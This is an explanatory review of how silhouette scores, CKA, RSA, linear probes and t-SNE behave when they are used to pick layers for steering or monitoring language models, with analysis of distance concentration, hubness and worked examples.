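# How far geometric clustering diagnostics can be trusted to choose where to intervene in a neural network

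## Layers, intervention sites and the five diagnostics

Geometric clustering diagnostics are scores and plots that describe how the internal states of a neural network group together, for example by the meaning or language of the inputs. Five are in wide use: the silhouette score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA), linear probes and t-SNE plots. Researchers originally developed them to check the output of clustering algorithms, to compare networks with one another or with brains, or to visualize high-dimensional data. Language model researchers now also compute them at each layer of a model to choose where to steer, edit or monitor it. Whether the diagnostics suit this purpose depends on what each one measures and what a researcher needs to know about a layer before changing it.

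### Activations and interventions

A transformer language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that is updated from layer to layer the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, or hidden state, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

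Two features of this design matter for choosing a layer. First, information that a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer deletes it, so a fact present at layer 10 may still be present at layer 20 even if no layer in between has used it. Second, an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, works on a small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and can therefore pick up a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

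To intervene on a network is to change its activations, or the weights that produce them, in order to change its output. The lightest method is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. In the common recipe, which Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use as their test case, a researcher collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, one response showing a behaviour and the other not. The steering vector v is the difference between the two average activations at the layer, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activation h:

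v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻)

h ← h + αv

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations with and without the behaviour, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Intervening at the best layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, Hundia and colleagues raised the share of multiple-choice answers favouring immediate rewards from 24% to 98%.

Weight editing lasts longer because it changes a layer's parameters, and therefore what the layer adds to the residual stream for every later input. Training against one layer may update all the weights, but part of the training signal comes from activations at that layer. All of these methods need an intervention site, meaning a layer and, where it matters, a token position.

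### The cost of trying every layer

Intervening at the wrong site can make a model perform worse. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientious answers one layer at a time. Steering at early layers had little effect, steering at layer 15 improved the model, and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering.

The most direct way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which tries the intervention at every candidate layer and measures the result. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. They had left out layers before layer 10 because earlier work had found them hard to steer. The best layer often differs between behaviours and models, so the sweep has to be repeated for each behaviour in each model. Their five behaviours in three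 models come to 1,650 runs.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a two-stage search, which scans all layers at strengths of −1 and +1, then tests the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. On a model with 32 layers, that would still mean up to 136 steered evaluations. Each takes little compute, because the score comes from the probabilities of two answer options. Evaluating open-ended text takes more, because the model must generate many responses in every trial and a second language model must grade them. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who describe this problem in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, capped their own searches at 50 trials. A complete search is impractical if the researcher wants to steer at several layers at once, because there are 4,960 ways to choose even three layers out of 32.

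Shortcuts for choosing a layer are therefore appealing. Nguyen and colleagues list probing accuracy, linear separability, differences between activations, and the habit of working in the middle third of the network. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another, silhouette scores, to pick the layer for safety training. Such diagnostics need only activations from the unsteered model, which researchers often already have from building the steering vector.

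### Readability, dominance and control

Suppose a researcher plots the layer 15 activations for a set of questions in English, Swahili and Bengali, and the three versions of each question cluster together. The researcher could easily draw three conclusions from the plot at once.

The first conclusion is readability, which means that a classifier that sees only the activations can tell which question the user asked. The second is dominance. Meaning dominates a layer's geometry if switching to a different question moves the activation further than switching to a different language or, more generally, a different surface form (wording, script or format). The third, and the one that matters for an intervention, is control, which means that changing the activations at layer 15 will change the model's answers in the intended way.

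The clumps are direct evidence about dominance, at least for the questions in the plot. They also make readability likely, because a classifier could assign each new activation to the nearest clump. Readability does not require clumps, however, since a meaning can be perfectly readable at a layer where language accounts for most of the distance between points. Control is a causal claim about later layers, and a plot of the activations at layer 15 does not show what those layers do.

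Monitoring a model requires readability on new inputs but not control, because a monitor reads activations without changing them. Robertson and colleagues note that the same directions can be used both to steer a behaviour and to detect it. There is still reason to expect the best layers for the two tasks to differ, because a reading site has to come after the layers that compute the meaning, while an intervention site has to come before the layers that use it.

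*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models counteract steering, found that steering Llama-3.3-70B worked better at layer 33 (41.3% of the way through the model) than at layer 50 (62.5%). The researchers were using an existing sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50, a tool that splits activations into separate features. They suspect that steering earlier helps because more layers remain to process the change. They concede that they chose layer 33 because it worked well, so the result is an illustration and only a weak measurement.

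The token positions used to find a layer can also differ from those used to build the steering vector. Robertson and colleagues look for promising layers using activations at the last token of the prompt, but they build the steering vectors from activations averaged over the response, because those vectors steer better.

### The depth baseline

The simplest alternative to any diagnostic is the depth baseline, which always picks the same relative depth, such as the middle layer. *Endogenous Resistance* follows this practice, targeting a depth of about 60% across models. For Gemma-2-27B-it, the researchers could not meet this target because autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. They tried layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where the resistance they wanted to study appeared more often.

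A diagnostic that does no better than the depth baseline is useless for choosing a site, however well it agrees with a sweep. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), for example, reports a success for probes. It trained Gemma-2-2B to steer its own features at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 in turn and found that layer 12 worked best. Probes that separated preferred from rejected responses were also most accurate there. But layer 12 is the candidate nearest the middle of the model, so choosing by depth alone gives the same answer without a probe, and a random pick among the four candidates would be right a quarter of the time.

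Another reason to include random choice as a comparison is that a selector can beat the unsteered model even if it chooses layers no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a random layer raised the probability of the desired answer, averaged across six personality traits, from 77.6% to 80.0%.

Robertson and colleagues also criticise fixed depths. In their experiments the useful layers varied a good deal between concepts, so researchers who use one layer for all of them may conclude that a concept is hard to steer when a good site exists at another layer. If they are right, a diagnostic could improve on the fixed-depth baseline, but this still has to be shown for each diagnostic.

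### Five ways to describe a layer

The silhouette score is the oldest of the five. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, started from the problem that a clustering algorithm told to find k groups will return k groups whatever the data look like. The silhouette was a check on the result. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Compute its average distance to each of the other groups as well, and let b(i) be the smallest of these. Then

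s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other. A value near 0 means it is about equally far from its own group and the nearest other group, and a value near −1 means it probably belongs in another group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all points. It stays the same if every distance is multiplied by the same number, but changes if a constant is added to every distance.

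Rousseeuw's main example was a table of Belgian students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from one another. Splitting the countries into two groups gave an average silhouette width of 0.28, which he read as fairly weak clustering, and three groups gave 0.33, the highest average for any number of groups. He also warned against trusting a high average, since seven identical objects and one distant outlier score 0.88.

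Rousseeuw compared several groupings of one data set, using the same distances each time. In layer selection, the researcher knows in advance which inputs share a meaning, so the grouping is fixed and the distances change from layer to layer.

CKA came out of a different question, namely which layer of one trained network corresponds to which layer of another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted a measure that could match up the layers of networks trained from different random starting points. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and let Y be a second table for the same inputs, from another layer or another network. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA is

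CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals a comparison of two other tables, the dot products between all pairs of inputs according to X and the same according to Y. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. A corrected version, which Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend when inputs are few and coordinates many, runs from −1 to 1.

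Rotating the activations or rescaling them uniformly doesn't change CKA, but stretching them in one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, because distances between inputs depend mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, and they argue that these directions carry meaningful information. They also prove that a measure that ignores every such stretch cannot distinguish one full-rank activation matrix from another when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs.

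RSA comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, which have no units in common: nobody knows which artificial neuron corresponds to which point in a brain scan. The method avoids the problem by comparing dissimilarities. For each system, the researcher computes how different the responses to each pair of inputs are and puts the results in a table. Writing d(X) and d(Y) for the entries of the two tables, each pair counted once,

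RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d(X) with d(Y)

The review *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". One of the tables can also express a hypothesis, with 0 for pairs that share a meaning and 1 for pairs that do not. The choice of dissimilarity matters because RSA often uses correlation distance, and Murphy and colleagues note that rotating the data can then change the result. That is awkward for a transformer because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole residual stream and the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

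A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activation h at one layer and outputs a probability for each possible label:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the researcher fits W and b to labelled examples without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a building. They use a probe to test whether a part of the model contains information about some factor, that is, whether the factor is readable there.

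Their results also show why readability is a poor guide to control. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the image that its input lacked, so the later layers must have made the existing information easier to extract. A researcher who chose the layer with the lowest probe error would intervene at the end of the network, where almost no computation is left to influence. Probes can also do well on untrained networks. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

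*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presents a method for looking at data. It places each high-dimensional point on a two- or three-dimensional map and is designed to keep close neighbours in the original space close on the map. The plot gives no score, so anyone who uses it to help choose a layer must judge by eye whether the points "group by meaning".

### Four points on a rectangle

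A small example shows how far the diagnostics can disagree. Take two questions, one about baking bread and one about repairing a bicycle, each in English and in Swahili. Suppose that at some layer the four activations form a rectangle. The two questions are 3 units apart horizontally and the two languages are 4 units apart vertically, so the diagonals have length 5.

The first grouping is by question. The English bread question shares its group only with the Swahili bread question, at distance 4, so a = 4. The bicycle questions lie at distances 3 and 5, which gives b = (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The silhouette of the English bread question is therefore (4 − 4)/4 = 0, and by symmetry the other three points score the same.

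When we group the points by language, the English bread question shares its group with the English bicycle question, so a = 3. The Swahili points lie at distances 4 and 5, so b = 4.5. The silhouette is (4.5 − 3)/4.5 = 0.33. Yang and colleagues look for the layer where the silhouette by question most exceeds the silhouette by language. Here the difference is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33, so they would be unlikely to choose this layer.

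A linear probe can still classify all four points correctly, using the rule "bicycle if the horizontal coordinate is above 1.5". A researcher could derive this rule from the two English points alone and apply it to the Swahili points without a mistake, because the question moves the activation in the same direction in both languages.

The remaining scores follow from the formulas above. The second table is a single column that marks the question or the language with −1 and +1 for CKA, and a table of zeros and ones for RSA.

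| Diagnostic | By question | By language |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0 | 0.33 |
| Linear CKA with the labels | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| RSA with the labels | 0 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe, share correct | 100% | 100% |

The layer's trace of the question is perfectly clean, but an RSA of 0 could be mistaken for evidence that there is none. CKA can give the opposite impression if the researcher compares the English activations directly with the Swahili ones, because subtracting the column means removes the constant offset between the languages and gives CKA its maximum value of 1. With two questions that result is automatic, but it holds for any number of questions as long as the Swahili points are the English points shifted by a fixed amount, however large.

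The silhouette by question depends on how far apart the languages are. It rises from 0 to 0.68 when the languages are 1 apart instead of 4, and falls to −0.46 when they are 40 apart, although the questions stay 3 apart and the probe's rule doesn't change. The silhouette therefore measures how large the differences in meaning are relative to the differences in language, not whether the meaning is present. Real activations also scatter, and a probe will start to fail when the scatter along the horizontal axis is large compared with 3, regardless of the distance between the languages.

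No diagnostic that takes only activations and labels as input can establish control on its own. Suppose two networks, P and Q, both have the rectangle's four activations at layer 15. In network P, the later layers take the topic of the answer from the horizontal coordinate. In network Q, the later layers use only the vertical coordinate, to set the language of the answer, and take the topic from the activations at earlier tokens. Adding the vector (3, 0) to the bread question's activation makes P explain how to repair a bicycle, while Q still answers about bread. Yet every diagnostic in the table has the same value for both networks, because their activations and labels are the same. In trained networks, a high score may still tend to go with successful steering, but steering experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

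## What high dimension does to distances

The rectangle has two coordinates, but an activation has hundreds or thousands. With that many dimensions, distances between points can become nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. The silhouette score then falls towards 0, even if the signal is perfectly clean. A related effect, hubness, makes a few points the nearest neighbours of very many others. Both effects depend on how the activations spread through the space, so a layer's width alone does not show how strong they are.

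### When nearest and farthest converge

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, compared the distances from a query point to the nearest and the farthest of n data points. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point in m dimensions, and keep n fixed while m grows. They proved that

if var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 for some p > 0, then P(Dmax ≤ (1 + ε) · Dmin) → 1 for every ε > 0.

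If the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. This is because each distance, raised to the power p and divided by its average, then converges to 1, and so do the largest and smallest of any fixed number of them.

Independent coordinates satisfy the condition because the squared distance is then a sum of m separate contributions, so its average grows in proportion to m but its standard deviation only in proportion to √m. Independence is not required, since Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other and distances still converge. The condition fails if all coordinates are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line however large m is. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, later proved the converse theorem,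 which can be used to identify when nearest neighbours stay meaningful in any number of dimensions.

The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest can fall quickly as dimensions are added. In a simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. When the points lay on a flat plane inside the larger space, the ratio stayed at its two-dimensional level however many coordinates the researchers added.

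The theorem concerns relative distances. As Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, point out, the gap between nearest and farthest need not shrink to zero; it only grows more slowly than the nearest distance does. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, worked out how the gap depends on the distance measure. They studied the family

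Lₖ(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵏ)^(1/k)

which includes Manhattan distance (k = 1) and ordinary Euclidean distance (k = 2). The gap grows as m^(1/k − 1/2). It therefore widens for Manhattan distance, stays about constant for Euclidean distance and vanishes for k of 3 or more. For uniform data, the gap divided by the nearest distance falls as 1/√m for every k, multiplied by a factor of 1/√(2k + 1). Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance thus raises the contrast by about 30%, while going from 1,000 coordinates to 4,000 halves it under either measure.

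### Why the silhouette tends to 0

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, apply the theorem to the silhouette. Dividing the top and bottom of Rousseeuw's formula by a gives

s = (b/a − 1) / max{1, b/a}

so the score depends only on the ratio b/a. Both a and b are averages of distances from the same point, so each lies between that point's nearest and farthest distances, and

Dmin/Dmax ≤ b/a ≤ Dmax/Dmin.

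When both bounds converge to 1, b/a does too, and the silhouette s tends to 0 however the points are grouped. The silhouette can range from −0.75 to 0.75 if the farthest point is four times as far away as the nearest, but only from −0.09 to 0.09 if it is 1.1 times as far away.

The theorem doesn't establish how close a real layer is to the limit. Wang and Ye cite a bound for uniform data under which Dmax/Dmin exceeds 1 by at most n(n − 1)/√(5πm). For 375 inputs and 3,584 coordinates, the bound is about 590, which is too large to be informative. It is also very loose: by direct calculation, the standard deviation of the distances for uniform data with that many coordinates is only 1% of their average. Activations are neither uniform nor independent across coordinates, so researchers have to measure the spread of the distances at each layer.

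### The four points with noise added

The rectangle example shows how concentration affects a comparison of layers. Suppose the two questions stay 3 apart and the two languages 4 apart, but each activation gains 5,000 coordinates of independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. Each noise coordinate adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the average squared distance between two points, for a total of 100. Because there are so many coordinates, this total varies little from pair to pair (its standard deviation is 2), so it is nearly constant.

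The distances of 3, 4 and 5 become √109 = 10.44, √116 = 10.77 and √125 = 11.18. For the grouping by language, a is now 10.44 and b is the average of 10.77 and 11.18, or 10.98. The silhouette falls from 0.33 to (10.98 − 10.44)/10.98 = 0.05, even though changing the question or the language moves the activation exactly as far as before.

| Diagnostic | By question: no noise | By question: noise | By language: no noise | By language: noise |
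|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Linear CKA with the labels | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| RSA with the labels | 0 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Rule on one coordinate, share correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RSA hardly changes, because the noise here adds nearly the same amount to every distance, and adding a constant to every entry does not change a correlation. A t-SNE map would not change at all if every squared distance grew by exactly the same amount. The two CKA values move closer together because CKA is biased in small samples.

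Suppose the noiseless rectangle is layer 10 of a model and the noisy one is layer 20. The difference between the two silhouettes, which Yang and colleagues use to choose a layer, is −0.33 at layer 10 and about −0.05 at layer 20. Their rule would prefer layer 20, even though the layers differ only in noise. If the questions were 4 apart and the languages 3, the same noise would make layer 20 look worse. Raw silhouettes therefore can't be compared between layers with different amounts of noise.

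Wang and Ye prove more generally that a score can misrank two groupings if each is scored in a different embedding space, even when the score ranks groupings correctly within each space. Their proof assumes that the spaces can differ by more than the groupings do, as happens in the example. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, likewise warn that distances are not comparable between spaces of different dimension, although rankings by distance within one space can remain useful.

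### How much of the space carries signal

Concentration is not fatal to clustering, because extra coordinates can bring signal as well as noise. Consider two groups of points in m dimensions. Each coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ, and in r of the coordinates the group means differ by δ. The average squared distance is about 2mσ² within a group and 2mσ² + rδ² between groups, so the silhouette is roughly

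s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + rδ²/(2mσ²)).

The score tends to 0 if r stays fixed while m grows, but it doesn't change if signal takes up a constant share of the coordinates, because r/m then stays the same.

A classifier is in a different position. Along the line that joins the two means, the groups are √r·δ apart and have a spread of σ. The ratio of these, the discriminability index d′, equals √r·δ/σ and does not depend on m. Substituting it gives

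s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + d′²/(2m)).

With d′ = 4, the best linear rule misclassifies about 2% of points in any number of dimensions, but the silhouette falls from about 0.25 in 10 dimensions to 0.04 in 100 and 0.001 in 4,000. A layer with a silhouette close to 0 may therefore still be an excellent reading site, although the best rule also becomes harder to find from limited examples as the number of dimensions grows.

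In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010), Houle, Kriegel and colleagues tested the role of relevant coordinates on artificial data with 10,000 points in 100 clusters. Every coordinate helped to distinguish the clusters in one series of the data, but only ten did in another, where the rest were noise. The contrast between nearest and farthest points fell in both series as the researchers added coordinates. They also ranked all points by their distance from each point in turn and scored how consistently members of the same cluster came first, where 0.5 means a random order and 1 a perfect one. At 640 coordinates, the clusters were easy to separate when every coordinate was relevant but barely separable when only ten were, with average scores below 0.6.

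Zimek and colleagues reach the same conclusion for outliers. A point that deviates in every coordinate stands out more as dimensions are added, and they write that concentration "per se is not the main problem". They attribute the difficulty mainly to irrelevant coordinates, which can hide a deviation that exists in only a few relevant ones. Their survey of the same year, *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, also treats concentration and irrelevant coordinates as separate problems.

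The width of a layer can also overstate its dimension. Let λᵢ be the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction. A common measure of effective dimension is

D_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

and for normally distributed activations the standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by their average, is √(2/D_eff). If 3,584 directions have equal variance, the relative spread is 2.4%. If a single direction holds 70% of the variance, the effective dimension is about 2 and the relative spread is close to 100%. Distances then do not concentrate, but they mostly measure position along that one direction, which may have nothing to do with meaning.

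### Hubs

Diagnostics that use nearest neighbours avoid absolute distances, but they are affected by hubness, in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines Nₖ(x) as the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of Nₖ is always k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, but its skewness changes with dimension. Skewness is the average of ((Nₖ − mean)/standard deviation)³, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large if a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

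Hubs arise near the mean of the data. When the dimension m is large, normally distributed points with unit variance lie in a thin shell about √m from the mean, with a few slightly closer than the rest. These few also have a smaller average distance to all the other points, and Radovanović and colleagues prove that this gap grows with dimension. For a point two standard deviations closer to the mean than is typical, the gap approaches 1 unit, while the distances from any one point have a standard deviation of only about 0.87. A small difference in position is therefore enough to put the point on the neighbour lists of many others.

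Real data behave less extremely. Across 50 data sets, the skewness of N₁₀ had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the data effectively occupy. Shuffling the values within each coordinate, which destroys the dependence between coordinates, usually raised skewness sharply. On one set of recordings with 617 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of about 14, it rose from 1.1 to 6.5. Projecting the data onto their leading principal components barely reduced hubness until the projection had removed nearly all the redundant coordinates. Reducing the dimension further can also remove information.

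Hubs also affect the silhouette. A hub is close to points in other groups, which lowers b, its average distance to the nearest other group. Radovanović and colleagues found that both hubs and outliers in several data sets had lower silhouettes than randomly chosen points. Outliers have a large a because they are far from the other points in their own group. A layer's average silhouette can therefore depend partly on how many hubs and outliers the sample contains.

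In language models, it matters which vectors the researcher compares. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. To predict the next token, a model compares its final activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The skewness of N₁₀ for these comparisons exceeded 40 in every model and data set, but the hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. On one data set, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

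Nielsen and colleagues report that comparing activations with one another, for instance to find the sentences most similar to a given one, generally does produce misleading hubs, even though distances did not concentrate in every case. They advise against making such comparisons without a correction for hubness. This evidence is more relevant to layer selection than the figure of 40, because the geometric diagnostics compare activations with activations.

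*GICDM* (2026), a study of distance-based measures for judging generated images, found hubness in all the image encoders it examined. In the least affected case, the most popular 1% of images appeared on neighbour lists more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared at all. Without hubness, the most popular 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1% of images would never appear.

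One common correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), penalises points that are similar to everything. *MINER* (2026), which retrieves images from text descriptions, uses it in the form

CSLS(t, i) = 2S(t, i) − r(t) − r(i)

where S(t, i) is the similarity between text t and image i, r(t) is the average similarity of t to its ten nearest images, and r(i) is the average similarity of i to its ten nearest texts. The same formula works for matching English sentences to Swahili ones. Suppose that a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the correct translation has 0.78, but the hub's average similarity to its neighbours is 0.75 and the translation's is 0.60. Leaving out r(t), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.85 and the translation 0.96, so the correct match wins.

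The corrected score depends on the other items in the test set, so researchers should use the same inputs at every layer. Houle and colleagues favour a different correction, in which two points count as similar if their lists of nearest neighbours overlap. It improved rankings considerably in their tests, provided the original distances already partly separated the clusters. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides existing methods into scaling, which includes CSLS, and centring, which moves the data so that no point is unusually central. It reports that scaling works better for matching texts with images.

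### The narrow cone and dominant dimensions

Transformer activations often share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction and form a narrow cone. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) cites studies from 2019 and 2024 that found transformer embeddings concentrated in narrow regions. The cone depends on where the average activation lies. Activations can also have dominant dimensions, a few directions in which they vary around that average far more than in the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel described such directions in language models in 2021 and called them rogue dimensions.

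*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much dominant dimensions can hide differences between groups of activations. It studied steering in models that accept text, audio and images, using 375 inputs that expressed five emotions. The main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions. A simple classifier computed the average activation for each emotion and assigned every input to the nearest average. On raw activations it was right only 24% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and one or two principal components dominated all five averages. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. After whitening, the same classifier was right more than 90% of the time.

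The emotion could therefore be read from the activations even though the raw distances between them barely reflected it. A researcher who judged those activations by silhouette or by a nearest-average rule would probably have rejected a good site for reading the emotion, though not necessarily a good site for intervening on it.

### What the corrections change

The rectangle, without the noise, shows what each correction does to the silhouette.

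| Treatment of the activations | By question | By language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 |
| Subtract the overall mean | 0 | 0.33 |
| Subtract each language's mean | 1 | −0.50 |
| Cosine distance after subtracting the overall mean | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Whitening | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the overall mean leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors from the origin. If the rectangle lay 100 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to its sides, all cosine similarities between the four points would exceed 0.998. After centring, they range from −1 to 0.28. The cosine silhouette is the same before and after centring because it depends on the ratios of the distances, not their size. A narrow cone therefore distorts a raw similarity value more than it distorts a silhouette.

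Cosine distance ignores differences in length, which helps if a few activations are much longer than the others but discards any information that length carries. It does not eliminate hubness in general, since *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that a central point can remain the nearest neighbour of most others under cosine distance. The effect weakens when texts form distinct clusters by topic, because the overall centre may then lie outside all of them.

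Subtracting each language's mean gives the most favorable result, a perfect silhouette of 1 by question. This is a good test of whether meaning is readable without the constant effect of language. It cannot show that meaning dominates the layer's geometry, because the subtraction removes the main competing effect.

Whitening has a similar drawback. It turns the rectangle into a square whether the languages are 4 apart or 40. It also enlarges directions with little variance, some of which may contain only noise. Because it gives all directions equal variance, it raises the effective dimension to its maximum, which brings back distance concentration.

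The last problem becomes extreme with few inputs. If the number of inputs is no larger than the width of the layer and no input is an exact linear combination of the others, full whitening places them all at the same distance from one another, so every silhouette is 0 for any grouping. A nearest-average classifier still labels every input correctly, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random, because each input pulls its own group's average towards itself. At these sample sizes, accuracy computed on the inputs used to fit the whitening is therefore uninformative. Wang, Dang and colleagues report accuracy from five-fold cross-validation, which tests the classifier on inputs it was not fitted to. Their figure of 90% avoids this problem if they also refitted the whitening for each fold.

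## What a t-SNE plot can and cannot show

Distance concentration pushes a silhouette score towards 0 but can leave a t-SNE plot almost unchanged, because t-SNE rescales the distances around each point. This rescaling makes t-SNE good at finding groups in high-dimensional data, but it also means the plot doesn't reliably show how well separated the groups are.

### From distances to a map

t-SNE begins by turning distances into probabilities. If xᵢ is the activation for input i, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

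p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. The scale σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each point has its own. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts every σᵢ until 2^H equals it, where H is the entropy of the probabilities p(j|i) in bits. Van der Maaten and Hinton interpret perplexity as a smooth count of a point's effective neighbours and give 5 to 50 as typical values. Points in crowded regions get a small σᵢ and points in sparse regions a large one, so a tight group and a loose group can look alike on the map.

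In the rectangle example, the English bread question has squared distances of 9 to the English bicycle question, 16 to the Swahili bread question and 25 to the Swahili bicycle question. With a perplexity of 2, t-SNE converts these into probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04.

The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points, and defines a matching quantity for the positions yᵢ on the map:

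qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls much more slowly with distance than the Gaussian used for the activations. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. The heavy tail lets moderately distant points move much further apart on the map, which opens gaps between groups. The width of those gaps depends partly on the method.

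Finally, t-SNE moves the map points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The penalty is large when near neighbours end up far apart on the map, but small when distant points end up close together. The original algorithm starts from random positions and takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent. In the first 50 steps it multiplies every pᵢⱼ by 4. This early exaggeration pulls groups into tight clumps that can still move past one another. The divergence has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

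### When real clusters appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* that t-SNE shows clusters if the data contain sufficiently distinct ones. During early exaggeration, each cluster on the map shrinks exponentially fast to a size that depends on how distinct it is in the data. Their proof does not rule out two clusters overlapping on the map, although they consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

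*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap for roughly spherical, well-separated clusters. With high probability, t-SNE places every point on the map at least twice as far from points outside its cluster as from points inside it. For normally distributed clusters with unit variance in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even though a typical point lies √d from its own centre. In 4,096 dimensions, these distances are 8 and 64.

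Such clusters have a silhouette of only about 0.004 by the approximation given earlier for two groups, although a linear rule could separate them almost perfectly. In this case, the t-SNE plot is a better guide to readability than the silhouette.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) sets out the limits of these guarantees. The guarantees describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but in Li and Mossel's experiments the map changed considerably after that phase. Arora and colleagues also assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas common software uses 12.

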